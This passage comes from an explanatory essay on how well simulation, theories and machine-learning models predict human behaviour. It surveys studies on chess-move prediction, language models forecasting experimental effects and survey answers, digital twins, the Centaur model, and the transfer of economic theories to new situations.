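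The second study deserves more weight because it was much larger; the first had only three chains of each kind. Neither study isolates mindreading well. How well someone retells a story depends partly on whether they were listening, and they can retell it well with no idea what their partner is feeling. The autistic chains' success in both studies counts against the old view that autistic people can't communicate well. It remains unclear whether similar people read each other's minds better. If they do, practice could be the reason, since autistic people spend much of their lives among non-autistic people, who may rarely have to work out what an autistic person means.

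### Mispredicting people like oneself

People often surprise one another, so having the same machinery is not enough for good predictions. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, argues that people's mistakes about one another show that they rely on a theory. She accepts that something like mirroring may help people recognize disgust and fear, but she disputes the claim that they also work out one another's beliefs and decisions by simulation.

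Her argument begins with an example from physics. Many people expect an inner tube that shoots out of a spiral waterslide to keep curving through the air, although it will go straight ahead as it falls. Someone who tested a scale model might measure carelessly, but those errors would fall on both sides of the right answer. When people all err in the same direction, they probably share a mistaken theory.

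Children make errors of this kind about minds. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult saw that one dish held red and green beads and another held yellow ones. Someone secretly moved a bead from the first dish into a bag, and only the child learned that it was green. When asked what color the adult thought the bead was, most children said red. A child who simulated the adult's ignorance should have said that the adult didn't know, while one who failed to set aside her own knowledge should have said green. The answer "red" makes sense if the child has a theory that people who don't know something get it wrong.

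Three-year-olds also misunderstand their own senses. In another experiment, one puppet wore a blindfold and the other had his hands stuck in his back pockets. When asked which puppet could tell whether the water in a cup was warm, the children did no better than chance. Although they had been seeing and touching things all their lives, they understood less about what people can learn by sight than adults who have never seen anything do.

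Adults sometimes expect people to behave better than they do. Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience became famous because hardly anyone expected the result. Before the first one, he described it to 14 Yale students, who guessed on average that about one person in a hundred would obey orders to give a stranger the strongest electric shock. Of the 40 participants, 26 did.

Simulation theorists can reply that the students' decision-making worked but had the wrong inputs. A student who only imagines the laboratory doesn't feel the pressure of a man in a gray coat telling him to go on. That seems a good answer in Milgram's case, and Saxe accepts a similar one for people's habit of assuming that others know what they themselves know. But she thinks this reply fails when errors follow a pattern that the inputs don't explain, as the children's answers about the beads do.

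Her best adult example comes from a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich. They asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good, but expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. If they had used their own minds as the model, they would have predicted even-handed answers like their own. They seem instead to have applied a cynical rule about other people.

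Stich and Nichols, who first used this argument against simulation theory, later withdrew part of it. They noticed that people are good at predicting what others will infer but bad at predicting biased decisions, and suggested that simulation produces the accurate predictions and some other process produces the inaccurate ones. Saxe disagrees, arguing that a theory that relies on shortcuts would also be right most of the time. Her evidence doesn't rule out a mixture of theory and simulation, and she proposes one herself, in which a theory of minds sets up the simulation and corrects it.

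On either view, people can share the machinery that produces a decision and still predict it badly. Milgram's students had the same kind of mind as his subjects, but anyone could have made a better forecast for the next 40 subjects just by reading his results.

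## How well models trained on human data predict people

Milgram's 40 participants are too few to reveal much about people in general, but chess players have left a much larger record of their decisions. They have played more than a billion games on the website Lichess, which stores every move and how long the player took to make it. Both players can also see every piece, so a predictor doesn't have to work out what a player knew about the position.

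Chess also offers a direct test of simulation by a dissimilar mind. Programs called engines play far better than any person. An engine's own choice of move can be used to predict what a person will play, much as Frank's friend runs her own decision system on his situation. An engine meets one of Goldman's two conditions for this method because it starts from exactly the same position as the player. It fails the other because it chooses its move by a very different process.

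### Engines and human moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested two chess engines, Stockfish and Leela, and introduced Maia, a neural network trained to predict the next move in games between people. Stockfish searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions using rules that human experts wrote. Leela combines a search with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Maia has the same basic design as Leela's network. Each of Maia's nine versions was trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength. The average rating on Lichess, where the games were played, is about 1,500, and one player in ten is above 2,000.

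| Program | Rating of the players it predicted best | Share of their moves it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, with its search limited to depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, with its search limited to depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, a very strong version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

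A typical chess position has at least 20 legal moves, so a random guess at a person's move would be right at most about one time in twenty. Stockfish is wrong about six times in ten, but that is still much better than chance, presumably because people usually avoid terrible moves, as Dennett's intentional stance would predict.

Limiting how far ahead Stockfish looks, which is the usual way to give people a chance against a chess engine, doesn't make it play more like a human. The strongest versions were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones, so weak players evidently make different mistakes from a weakened engine.

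Each version of Maia predicted players most accurately when they were close to the level it was trained on. The lowest accuracy was 46 percent, when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted 1100-rated players, and this equaled the best result for either engine. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes. Adding search made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting people, although search gives engines much of their strength.

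More recent programs do better still. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compare several of them on 884,049 positions from fast online games:

| Program | Share of human moves it predicted |
|---|---|
| Original Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

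Allie uses a search, which improves its predictions by 0.2 points, so searching doesn't always make a program worse at predicting people.

No program could predict 100 percent of moves, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Researchers call the best achievable score the noise ceiling, which *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) defines as the limit that remains after allowing for the randomness in people's responses. It's unclear how far 57.1 percent is from the ceiling for chess. It's also unclear how well a strong human player would predict the moves, because these comparisons are between programs.

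The results support Goldman's view that simulation works badly when the simulator's process differs from the target's. But they also show that a model can make up for the difference by training on human data. The main difference between Leela's network and Maia's is that Leela's learned from its own games and Maia's from human games. Monroe and colleagues used the same design for Maia-3 and for a new version of Leela that beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

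Maia's training may have given it something like a human player's intuition, which would fit the view that only similar minds can predict each other. If so, a machine can acquire the necessary similarity from records of what people do, so one that starts out unlike people could still learn to predict them, given enough records.

Maia predicts the moves that chess players of a given strength tend to make. *Matilda* (2026) describes attempts to predict one particular player. Further training on that player's games improved Maia's accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points, but required at least 5,000 games. A newer program, Maia4All, starts from its records of other players and needs only about 20 games from the new player.

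### The average effect of an experiment

Everyday behavior is more open-ended than chess, where a player chooses from a short list of moves. Language models are trained on what people write about that behavior, and researchers have tested how well they predict three things: the average effect of an experiment, a particular person's answers, and the distribution of answers across a population.

Suppose researchers want to know whether an article about flooding makes people more willing to pay for better drains. They show the article to a random half of their participants and ask everyone how much they would pay. The article's effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

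*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 social science experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as many different Americans would, with and without each treatment, and took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

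In the published version, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) describe GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. This is a demanding comparison, because the average of many people's guesses is usually more accurate than a typical guess. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public at GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model wasn't just repeating results from its training data.

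Predictions can correlate highly with results and still be the wrong size. If three treatments raise people's answers by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the true effect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. It also did less well on a second collection of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, although pooled expert forecasts were no better. Human forecasters had no clear advantage in either collection. But human forecasts can be far from the truth, as those of Milgram's students were, so matching them doesn't always mean predicting well.

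*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested several models more recent than GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Vivalt gave them the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized experiments, and asked how large the effects would be. They couldn't search the web, and the studies' results came out only after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers.

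| Forecast | Median error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| No effect at all | – | 0.040 |

The errors are in standard deviations of whatever the study measured. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a median error of 0.053 is about half a point. Most of the effects were small, so forecasting no effect doesn't do terribly. GPT-5.1, an older model, had a mean squared error of 0.030 on the same questions.

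Even a perfect forecast of a treatment's true effect would differ from the reported result, because a study with a limited number of participants measures the effect with some error. Vivalt corrects for this by subtracting the square of each result's standard error from the squared error of the forecast. Where the standard errors were available, the remaining, avoidable error was 0.015 for Astra, less than half the 0.032 for the simpler forecast, the average of the other papers. Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same effects, so it's unclear whether economists would have done as well.

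Models seem to predict some subjects less accurately than others. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on the outcomes of 276 field experiments, with particular difficulty on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. This pattern fits the view that outsiders can't fully understand a way of life, but human forecasters might find the same experiments difficult too. The experiments also came from well-known economics research that may have been covered in the models' training data, so the overall 78 percent is weaker evidence than Vivalt's results.

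### Predicting a particular person

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues tried to predict the survey answers of 1,052 individual Americans. They have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, then answered questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. Opus 5.5 predicted those answers from various kinds of information about the person. The researchers left out questions that overlapped too much with the interview or with each other.

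| Prediction | Share of survey answers it matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5, with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5, with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5, with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always give the same answer twice, so it makes sense to compare the model with how well they reproduce their own answers. The simplest way is to divide one score by the other. This gives Opus 5.5 about 92 percent of the participants' own consistency, but by the same measure, guessing the most common answer every time gets 75 percent. A more informative calculation asks how far the model gets from the most common answer toward the participants' own consistency:

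(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

On this measure, demographic facts alone get the model only about 5 percent of the way.

A very good predictor could match participants' answers more often than the participants match their own earlier answers, so their consistency isn't strictly a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose Frank has an 80 percent chance of saying yes whenever someone asks him whether most people can be trusted. Two of his answers will match only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), but a friend who always predicts "yes" will be right 80 percent of the time.

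The interviews directly contained the answers to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, they probably don't have a supervisor at work. That inference takes general knowledge of how people live, which the model already had. The model didn't need much detail about each person, since it still matched 67.1 percent of the answers when the researchers removed four-fifths of each interview.

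The two-hour interviews didn't help predict choices in economic games, in which participants decided how to divide real money or whether to cooperate. The interviews may not have shown how much participants would give up for what they valued. Given the interview and other survey answers, Opus 5.5's predictions were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21. The model predicted that people would act more like rational earners than they did.

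Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a weaker result across a wider range of topics. They created "digital twins" of real people by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, including ones on luxury goods, online privacy and the use of algorithms in hiring.

| What the twin's answers were based on | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
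|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1, with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1, with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1, with more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the difference between the person's and the twin's answers, as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Almost nine-tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers came from what GPT-4.1 already predicted for people in general. The second column measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins who also gave higher answers. This tendency was weak, and several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

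### How a correlation of 0.85 can coexist with one of 0.20

GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 was across experiments, while the digital twins' 0.20 was across people. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second. Suppose that Frank and his brother rate three things from 1 to 7, and a model makes the same predictions for both of them:

| | Beer | Trams | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 7 | 3 | 2 |
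| His brother | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Prediction for either brother | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The model's predictions correlate at 0.94 with Frank's answers to the three questions and at 0.87 with his brother's, because both brothers like beer more than rain. But the predictions don't help determine which brother likes beer more.

This kind of knowledge is especially useful for predicting the results of experiments, because averaging cancels out most individual differences. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 1,000 people's answers has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A model that knows how people in general react to an article about flooding can predict the article's average effect without knowing anything about Frank.

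In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated success at predicting the average answer to each question from success at predicting how individual answers differ from that average. They used four datasets, including Peng and colleagues' studies. In those studies, the model's average prediction for each question had a correlation of 0.77 with people's average answer. But once Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average, the best predictions accounted for only 4.4 percent of the remaining variation. Across the four datasets, this figure ranged from 1.8 to 10.8 percent.

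Some of that variation is random, so no predictor could account for all of it. In one of the four sets, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2 percent of the variation was stable. The model accounted for 5.3 percent, about a twelfth of what was possible. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, knowing that someone gives high ratings in general won't reveal that they like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less.

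In all four sets, predicting that each person would give the other participants' average answer was more accurate than using the language model. This method has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, but it's still a sensible minimum standard for anyone who claims to have simulated a particular person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) similarly recommends comparing simulated people with a simple table of how real people with the same demographics answered.

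This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' results, since Opus 5.5 clearly did better than guessing the most common answer. The newer model may be part of the explanation, but the questions probably matter too. Opus 5.5 had a lot of information from interviews and surveys about people's politics, religion and families, and had to predict their answers on those subjects. Peng and colleagues' twins often had to answer questions that had little to do with the information they were given. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within one dataset. The model captured 13.4 percentage points of the variation specific to particular people and questions when the questions were about policies, but only 0.4 points on the other questions.

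The models also missed some of the useful information in each person's records. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula to the same records that accounted for 9.0 percent of the variation in Peng and colleagues' studies, about twice as much as the language model. The formula was fitted using other participants' data, which showed how the records related to each question, whereas the language model had to infer this without that data. Language models do seem to infer some of these relationships. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), three language models predicted missing survey answers from the known ones, generally better than methods that only measured how similar the questions' wording was.

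These studies compare models with simple methods or with people's own later answers, not with predictions by friends or spouses. A friend of Frank's might predict him better than a digital twin because she has seen what he does as well as heard what he says. But the couples Kruger and Gilovich studied misjudged each other despite having lived together, so her advantage may be smaller than she thinks.

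### The spread of answers in a population

A pollster doesn't need to know what Frank thinks, as long as the right proportion of people in the poll agree with him. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 language models on this task, using 20 sets of data that ranged from moral dilemmas to economic choices. The models had to predict what share of a group would choose each answer. In simplified form, the score is:

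S = 100 × (1 − D(people, model) / D(people, equal shares))

D, the distance between two sets of shares, is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Suppose 80 percent of people answer yes to a question and 20 percent answer no. Predicting equal shares would give a D of 0.30. A model that predicts 68 percent yes and 32 percent no has a D of 0.12, which is 40 percent of that, so it scores 60. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does worse than equal shares scores below zero.

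The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and larger models generally did better, so current ones would probably score higher. Scores had a 0.94 correlation with performance on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. The benchmark has no human forecasters for comparison, and people might find it hard too, since few could say what share of Latin Americans or Africans hold a particular opinion.

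Training a language model to be a helpful assistant improved its predictions when most people agreed but made them worse when people were divided. This makes sense, since an assistant learns to give one good answer rather than the range of answers a divided population gives. The models also had particular trouble predicting religious and ideological groups.

Park and colleagues' work with Opus 5.5 suggests that more recent models still portray people as more alike, and their opinions as more consistent, than they really are, although giving the models information about individuals helps.

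| Measure | Real participants | Opus 5.5, with demographic facts | Opus 5.5, with interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, compared with participants' | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Simulated conservatives and liberals hold fewer opinions that don't fit their politics than real ones do. The simulated participants also reacted too strongly to experiments. In five that Park and colleagues repeated, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones but were typically about five times too large. Vivalt's models, which forecast effects directly instead of simulating each participant, predicted sizes much closer to the real ones. The experiments were different, so the results aren't directly comparable,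 but a model may predict people better by reasoning about them than by imitating them one at a time.

Further training on human answers can make a simulated population more realistic. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and trained a model on 170 of them. Its predictions for the other 40 matched the distribution of people's answers 26 percent better than before this training.

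A model's predictions can match the spread of human answers more closely without becoming more accurate for individuals. For example, shuffling the predictions among participants would leave the spread unchanged but give nearly everyone a prediction meant for somebody else. Ahn and colleagues found that further training on human answers raised the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions in Peng and colleagues' studies from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the variation it captured that was specific to particular people and questions fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7.

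## Whether such predictions hold in new and counterfactual situations

A model can fit people's past behavior closely and still go wrong when something changes. Suppose a tram company has years of records showing which passengers buy single tickets, which buy day passes and which ride without paying, and it fits a model to them. The company could then ask about situations that differ more and more from those in the records, which form a rough ladder of novelty:

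| What is new | What the company wants to predict | How it could check |
|---|---|---|
| The people | What someone who has just moved to the city will buy | Watch what they buy |
| The items | How many passengers will buy a three-day pass, which the company has never offered | Put it on sale |
| The task | Whether passengers will give up their seats to strangers | Watch them on the tram |
| The incentives or institutions | How people will travel if the city makes trams free | Wait until the city does it, or study a city that has |
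| Conditions that never occur | Which fares passengers would think fair if they knew every consequence and had thought about it for a century | None |

The rungs overlap, and the difficulty of a prediction also depends on how much the records vary. It is easier to predict how passengers will respond to a new price halfway between two old ones than to a new price ten times as high.

Economists often have to predict the effects of new institutions. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) cites Daniel McFadden's 1974 prediction of demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's new rapid transit system, and a 2013 prediction of how changes to Boston's school choice system would affect demand for its schools. Researchers could compare these predictions with the results once the changes had happened. Estimating how reliable such predictions are in general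 requires data from before and after many changes. For counterfactual predictions, there is never any data from after the change, because the change didn't happen.

### Would a similar mind keep up with the change?

In a hypothetical case, the tram company's ticket inspectors work only in the mornings, so nearly everyone pays in the morning and many people don't in the evening. After the company moves its inspectors to the evening, a model that has learned only this pattern will still predict that nearly everyone pays in the morning. Frank's friend can do better by imagining that she is on an evening tram and knows about the inspectors. Her own decision system responds to the new situation in roughly the way other passengers' do, so she predicts that they will now pay in the evening. The best reason to expect simulation to work in new situations is that a similar mind's response changes along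 with its target's, which a fitted pattern's predictions may not do.

But a causal model would change its prediction too. If it represents that people pay because they fear a fine, the only further input it needs is the inspectors' new hours. Richens and Everitt proved that a predictor must contain a causal model if it can always make the best bet under such changes. Even a model with no psychology could have learned to adjust its predictions to the inspectors' hours if the company had changed those hours several times before.

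A predictor whose mind resembles the target's also needs the right inputs, which the students Milgram asked to predict his results may have lacked. Each method should be judged by how well it copes with change in practice, and most of the evidence on this concerns models.

### Centaur

Centaur is the best-known attempt to predict human behavior across many tasks. It is also one of the models whose moral ratings changed too little when Schröder and colleagues reworded the scenarios. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from the language model Llama 3.1 and a dataset they call Psych-101. The dataset contains 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. Many of the experiments involve choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines.

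Binz and colleagues kept Llama's original connection strengths fixed and added a set of adjustable ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the total. They trained these for about five days to predict the parts of the text that recorded people's choices. For each choice, the model was given the instructions and everything that had happened to that person so far, including their earlier choices.

They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood:

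−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, and N is the number of choices. Lower scores are better. Raising e to the power of minus the score turns it back into a typical probability. For example, a model that gives 0.9 to one actual choice and 0.4 to another has a typical probability of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In those terms, the results were:

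| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialized psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A familiar kind of task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had left out of the training data, and it predicted their behavior better than the specialized models in all but one experiment. The new story replaced spaceships in search of treasure with magic carpets but kept the structure of the task the same. The task with three options was also close to the training data, because Psych-101 includes similar tasks with two options and with more than three.

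Logical reasoning was a bigger change, since Psych-101 contains no experiments on it. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers per question. Giving every answer the same probability would score 20 percent, so Centaur's 19 percent is poor evidence that it can predict how people reason, even though it beat Llama. Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did in six other experiments, on subjects including moral decisions and economic games, but in one of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

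Seeing a person's earlier choices helped Centaur a lot. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on waiting for money, it did about as well as the specialized models, but no better, when it had to predict each choice without seeing the others. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole sessions with its own choices in place of a person's. In one task, its average score was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8.

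### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Someone who has pressed the same key six times in a row will probably press it again, and an observer can predict this without knowing what the keys do. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from predicting habits like this. They found that Centaur beat the specialized models on some tasks even without a description of the task, and did worse than them on others without the person's earlier choices. A predictor that relied only on habits might do well with new people but wouldn't account for a change in the payoffs.

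In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with a command always to press J. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. But it did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of the information they removed.

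The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it seems. Liu and Ding reason that a model that understood the command would always answer J. But Centaur is meant to predict what a person did, and the rest of the transcript shows that person also pressing other keys. Anyone reading it would conclude that the person was ignoring the command and predict accordingly. The choices-only result is more worrying, because it shows how well a predictor can do on some of these tasks without knowing what people are choosing between. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks that four tasks are too few to refute the whole approach but enough "to shift the burden of proof."

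Oh and Gobet have since run a broader test. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the text of 27 experiments in stages. They measured how much of each model's predictive ability survived with this formula:

R = (ln k − altered score) / (ln k − original score)

A predictor that gives each of k options the same probability scores ln k, so R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance.

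| What eight of the models could see | Average R |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The person's choices, with phrases such as "some points" in place of what they saw and won | −0.12 |
| The person's choices and a list of the options | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions did little harm to the predictions, as Liu and Ding had found, perhaps because a reader can usually work out the rules from the play. Hiding what people saw and won made the predictions worse than chance. So Xie and Zhu's finding holds for some tasks but not for most. However, the models had not been trained on text with these details hidden, which may explain some of the decline.

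A different objection is that Centaur performs only one task. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) imagine a demon that can describe any task perfectly, including the steps taken to perform it. People solve a memory test and a gambling game in different ways, but in both cases Centaur reads the beginning of a story about a person in an experiment and predicts how it continues. If the demon compared all 12,720 pairs of Centaur's 160 experiments, it would find the same task every time, so Orr and colleagues deny that Centaur is a general model of the mind.

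By this standard, Frank's friend also performs a single task, predicting Frank, whether Frank is at work or in the café. This is a reasonable argument against calling Centaur a theory of how people think, but it has little bearing on how well Centaur predicts them. Orr and colleagues see no contradiction in also celebrating its ability to finish the stories. If their description is right, Centaur is an outside model, and the remaining question is whether its predictions hold in new and counterfactual situations.

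### Smaller models and unfamiliar experiments

Centaur doesn't need to be so large to predict new people in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet matched it with a model less than a hundredth of its size. Size matters more in experiments unlike those in the training data. For these, they used 18 experiments from Psych-201, a larger collection from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. These are the typical probabilities the models gave to people's actual choices:

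| | Eight models trained on Psych-101 | Best model without that training |
|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 58–60% | 52% |
| New experiments | 36–45% | 42% |

Only three of the 14 models that Oh and Gobet trained beat the best untrained one on the new experiments. The comparison is a little unfair to the others, since most are much smaller than the untrained model. Still, it suggests that a model's general knowledge can matter more in a new experiment than its practice at predicting people in old ones. More participants in the same 160 experiments would probably help little, because each doubling of the data brought a smaller improvement. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but they didn't test this.

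Training on psychology experiments can still help a model predict behavior in a distant field. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on nine studies in which people read computer code and answered questions about it, such as what a program would print. Centaur beat Llama in seven of the nine, tied in one and did slightly worse in the other. The average improvement was small, about 0.17 standard deviations.

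Some of this improvement came from learning the answer format. When Lehmen and colleagues removed all the useful information, Centaur's advantage over Llama grew, presumably because Centaur had learned to predict one-character answers. But Centaur also made slightly better use of the code and task descriptions than Llama did, and relied less on people's previous answers. The two studies in which Centaur did not outperform Llama both concerned "atoms of confusion," small snippets of code that people tend to misread. Training on human choices in general may not help a model predict which lines of code people will misread.

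Some researchers want to use such models in place of participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) suggests, for instance, simulating a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits on a planning task. It also calls for continually checking the simulations against data from real people. That is sensible, but it limits how far simulations can replace participants, because predictions most need checking for kinds of experiments nobody has run.

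### When a theory transfers better than a pattern

Experiments on gambling show more precisely how patterns fitted to existing data fail in new situations. Andrews and colleagues used data from 44 groups of people who had said what guaranteed amount of money they would consider as good as a lottery. They compared two economic theories with two standard machine-learning methods. Expected utility theory assumes that people average the value they place on each prize, weighted by its probability. Prospect theory also allows that people may treat small chances as larger than they are. The machine-learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression, find patterns without assuming any theory of choice.

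Within a single group, the machine-learning methods predicted better in 38 of the 44 cases, though not by much. Prospect theory's errors averaged 1.06 times those of the random forest, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times. When Andrews and colleagues fitted each method to one group and tested it on another, the theories predicted better. The researchers divided each method's error by the smallest error any of the methods could achieve when fitted to the new group. In the middle 90 percent of cases, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

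The machine-learning methods fell behind when the lotteries changed, not when only the people did. In 30 of the groups, each from a different country, people had judged almost exactly the same lotteries, and the methods transferred about equally well among those groups.

An example adapted from Andrews and colleagues shows why. Suppose people consider a 50 percent chance of $10 as good as $3 for certain, and this is the only fact a predictor has. A simple version of expected utility gives x dollars a value of x^r. To fit the fact, r has to satisfy:

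0.5 × 10^r = 3^r, so r ≈ 0.58

Another lottery pays $20 with a 10 percent chance and $10 otherwise. The theory values it at (0.1 × 20^r + 0.9 × 10^r)^(1/r), or about $10.87. A decision tree, the building block of a random forest, was trained only on the answer $3, so it predicts $3 again, although this lottery can't pay less than $10. If people actually value the lottery at $11, the theory is off by only about 13 cents.

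More varied training data narrows the gap. The random forest did especially badly when trained on groups in which every lottery had the same two prizes, and its disadvantage shrank when it was trained on three groups at once. Unlike language models, these methods start with no knowledge of money or people, so the results don't show that a language model would make the same mistakes.

Theory and machine learning also work well together. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which entrants studied people's choices between lotteries in 210 problems, then predicted choices in 60 new ones. The paper expresses each model's accuracy as a number of people, where a model worth 20 people predicts the next person's choices as well as the average choices of 20 others would.

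| Entry | Rank among 20 | Worth in people |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning combined with a behavioral theory | 1 | 23.7 |
| The best theory without machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
| The only entry without any behavioral theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The first two were too close to separate statistically. Both relied on a theory called BEAST, which assumes that people compare the average payoffs of two options but also imagine a few possible outcomes of each. As *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* sets it out, a simulated person chooses option A over option B if:

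(difference in average payoff) + (difference in imagined outcomes) + noise > 0

In a choice between $3 for certain and a 10 percent chance of $32, the gamble is worth $3.20 on average, 20 cents more than the certain option. But someone who imagines playing it three times has a 73 percent chance (0.9³ ≈ 0.73) of imagining no wins. In that case, the certain option comes out $3 ahead in the imagined outcomes, which outweighs the gamble's 20-cent advantage. Without the noise and biases it also includes, BEAST would predict that about 73 percent of people take the $3.

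The hybrid also beats deep learning on large datasets, according to a later summary by Plonsky and colleagues, so more data doesn't make the theory redundant. The version of their paper published in 2025 reports that theory can improve predictions even where it predicts poorly by itself. But a computer can run BEAST without wanting money, and can likewise represent temptation without feeling it.

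### Games that nobody had played

Language models can apply a theory to situations its inventors never considered. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, give the example of a game in which one player decides how much of $20 to give to another. If people usually give between $6 and $9, a researcher could match their behavior by instructing a language model to pick a random number in that range. But a player with only $5 can't give that much. Telling the model that it is "self-interested but fair" might match behavior in the original game equally well, and the model can also apply that description to the smaller sum.

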